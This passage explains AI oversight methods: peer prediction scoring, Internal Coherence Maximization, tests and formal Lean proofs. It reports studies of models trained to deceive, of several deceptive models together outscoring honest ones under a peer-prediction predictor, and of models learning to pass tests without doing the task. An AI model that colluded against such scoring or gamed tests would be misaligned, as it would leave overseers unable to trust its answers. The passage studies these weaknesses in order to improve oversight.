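Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores over answers with low ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the only predictor was a model with 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth of Llama's size. Training on the direct verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

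Peer prediction had the largest advantage over a direct judge when the models being judged were much stronger than the one judging them. A direct judge was worse than random guessing at telling honest answers from deceptive ones when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when they were more than 100 times larger. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak predictor can't work out the answer itself, so it relies heavily on the answer it has just read. Its predictions then improve a lot if that answer is honest and get much worse if it is deceptive.

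A stronger predictor can do worse than a weaker one. In one comparison, scores from a predictor with 0.5 billion parameters correlated at 0.19 with whether answers were right, while scores from one with 7 billion correlated at −0.16. Direct judges did better with more parameters, reaching 0.24 at 7 billion. A developer would therefore have to choose the predictor by testing several on questions with known answers.

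### A misconception that every participant shares

For bare yes-or-no answers, the rule works much like a majority vote. In the table above, C would also come last if "yes" were a popular misconception and only C answered correctly.

A longer answer can sometimes avoid this, but only if it describes the popular mistake as well as the truth. Suppose C explains that the answer is no, but that most models say yes because they confuse two similar words. This explanation helps the predictor guess that A and B said yes. If it raises the predicted probability of each yes from 50% to 80%, C scores 0.94 and comes first. Qiu and colleagues also note that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong.

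If all three models share the misconception, they all say yes and score 0.94 each. A model that discovered the truth and simply answered no would score −1.83. Training on these scores would reward the misconception and penalize the first model to abandon it.

This doesn't contradict the method's mathematical guarantee, which covers honesty but not accuracy. A model that repeats a popular myth it believes is still being honest. If all the models and predictors have the same expectations about how answers are related, no model can raise its expected score by being the only one to misreport what it believes. A second theorem gives approximately the same guarantee when expectations differ, given enough participants and predictors.

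The guarantee also doesn't cover models that deceive together. With four models and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two of the models were deceptive. With a much smaller predictor, honest answers still scored higher when two models were deceptive, but results were mixed with three.

How well the scores track accuracy also varies by subject. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy was 0.80 across areas of mathematics, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy. Popular misconceptions are likely to be common in general knowledge, so shared mistakes could be part of the reason.

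### Labels that fit together

Peer prediction compares answers from different models. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) instead looks for agreement within one model (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*). It starts with unlabeled claims, such as "this solution is correct", and searches for the labels that fit together best according to a pretrained model. It then trains the model on those labels. Unlike weak-to-strong generalization, which uses unreliable labels to bring out what a model knows, ICM doesn't need any labels to start with.

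The search tries to maximize

U = α × (sum of the log probabilities of the labels) − (number of contradictions)

The model assigns each label a probability, given all the other claims with their labels. The weight α starts at 50. Labels contradict each other when they break a simple rule, for example that answers A and B can't each be better than the other.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the idea with four claims about which of two behaviors is more harmless. Two favor honest behavior, such as telling the truth over lying, and the other two reverse the comparisons. The table adds made-up probabilities to show how the score works.

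| Labels | Probability of each label given the others | U |
|---|---|---|
| The claims that favor honesty are true, the others false | 90% | −21 |
| The claims that favor honesty are false, the others true | 60% | −102 |
| All four claims are true | 99% | −6 |

The first set of labels scores far higher than the second because it matches the model's idea of harmlessness. But the third set scores highest, although it contradicts itself, because labels that are all the same are easy to predict. The search therefore repairs contradictions as it goes instead of relying only on the penalty:

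1. Give random labels to a few claims, usually eight.
2. Pick another claim, which may already have a label, and give it the label the model finds most probable in light of the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways to relabel the claims involved and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if U has risen. If U has fallen by an amount d, keep the change anyway with probability e^(−d/T).
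5. Return to step 2, gradually lowering T so that the search accepts fewer and fewer changes for the worse.

Accepting some bad changes early on helps the search escape from a poor start.

On Alpaca, a dataset of paired chatbot answers, the researchers trained one model on ICM's labels and another on human labels, with one person labeling each pair. They scored both against the majority of four people's labels. The model trained on ICM's labels matched the majority 68.0% of the time, compared with 65.5% for the other. The small difference suggests that a model trained on its own judgments can predict a small panel's verdict at least as well as one trained on single human labels.

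The advantage was much larger on a task that people do badly. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, people correctly identified the man's post 60% of the time. A model trained with ICM did so 80% of the time, about as often as one trained on correct labels. The model already contained the information it needed for the task, and human labels would have hidden some of it.

ICM also did well on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, scoring 90.9% compared with 92.0% for correct labels. It therefore doesn't always produce the answers most people believe. But people have written a lot about well-known myths, so a model can learn that they are myths. A misconception that few people have noticed would be a harder test.

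Wen and colleagues then used a version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained a reward model on 5,000 pairs of answers labeled by ICM, then used it to train the assistant. On average, this assistant did about as well as one trained the same way with Anthropic's own human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on math and coding.

Another Anthropic reward model scored the assistants, so the scores don't measure how useful people found them. In a direct test of the two Sonnet-based reward models, the one trained on 5,000 human labels was better on average. Human labels helped especially on two difficult sets of questions, where ICM's reward model did little better than chance.

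ICM can't discover an arbitrary preference. The researchers made up a rule that a poem is better if it mentions the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. For the same reason, ICM can't work out a company's unwritten policy or a decision that a group has the authority to make. People still have to say what they want and check that the model interprets it correctly.

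### When something other than the truth fits together

A set of labels can be coherent without being true. Sorting political statements by whether they sound left-wing or right-wing gives coherent labels, and sorting claims by whether most people believe them might too.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They compared a variant of ICM that needs less compute with other methods that use no labels or only labels from easier tasks. When the task was to judge whether politicians' statements were true, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. On math problems, the methods did worse when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions.

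All the existing methods also did worse under at least some other realistic conditions. One was a training set with almost no examples of the problem to detect, such as a set of computer commands of which 99% were safe. Another was a mixture of math problems and political opinions, where a good method would give high confidence on the math and low confidence on the opinions. Combining several methods helped only partly.

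Overseers can test for features they suspect, such as political leaning or agreement with a user. But if they don't notice a feature and have no verified answers, they can't tell from high coherence whether the model has learned the wrong thing.

### Outcomes and tests

An external check doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer. For example, a person can score forecasts against what happened without being a good forecaster.

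Outcomes can arrive too late to prevent harm, and some are never observed. A court learns whether a released defendant came back, but not whether a detained one would have. Outcomes also depend partly on luck, so overseers need many of them to judge how reliable a model is.

Tests give faster answers. A person who couldn't write a program can still run it and check whether the results are right. But tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include. If a program fails on 1% of inputs, 100 randomly chosen tests have a 37% chance of all missing the fault, and 300 have a 5% chance. A model trained on the tests may also learn to pass them without doing the task, as in the earlier experiment that rewarded programs for passing two simple tests.

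The tests can also be wrong. Elasky and colleagues ran debates about programs from BigCodeBench, a public set of coding tasks, and found through the arguments that some tests didn't match the written instructions. Such tests could accept a program that didn't do what people had asked for, or reject one that did. A critic can help by pointing out what the tests leave out, so that a person can add a test for it.

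Even a perfect answer key has limits for training. In the math experiment by Kenton and colleagues, training with the key produced the most accurate model, but the gap between rewards on training problems and on new problems was larger than with the AI judge. An answer key also checks only the final answer, so it rewards a lucky guess as much as a sound solution.

### Proofs that nobody has to follow

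A formal proof covers every case, including those nobody thought to test. Mathematicians write it in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Checking the proof this way takes no skill, even if finding it took a great deal.

*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026. He had found the proof of this 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community, 2026), and would take more than six months to read at one line per second without a break. The Lean community certified it as correct the day after its release,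 following several independent checks.

No person or panel had to be better at mathematics than Claude for this to work. People still had to make a few judgments, but these were much easier than following the proof. They had to confirm that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis, since a small change in a definition could turn it into an easier theorem. The hypothesis takes only a few lines to state in Lean, so many mathematicians could examine those lines closely. People also had to make sure that the proof relied only on accepted axioms, and they had to trust the checking software, which is why independent checks were useful.

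A proof checker also can't decide whether a theorem is worth proving or explain why it is true. A much shorter version of the proof, at 76,000 lines, appeared on November 25 and may be easier to understand. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, reported that his computer checks had confirmed both versions.

Most questions in AI oversight have not been stated in a form that a proof checker could use. Nobody has a formal definition of an abusive comment or of good medical advice. Developers can sometimes prove part of what they want, for example that a program never writes to files outside a certain folder. But somebody still has to decide whether that is the right rule, and the proof doesn't rule out the program deleting something important inside the folder.
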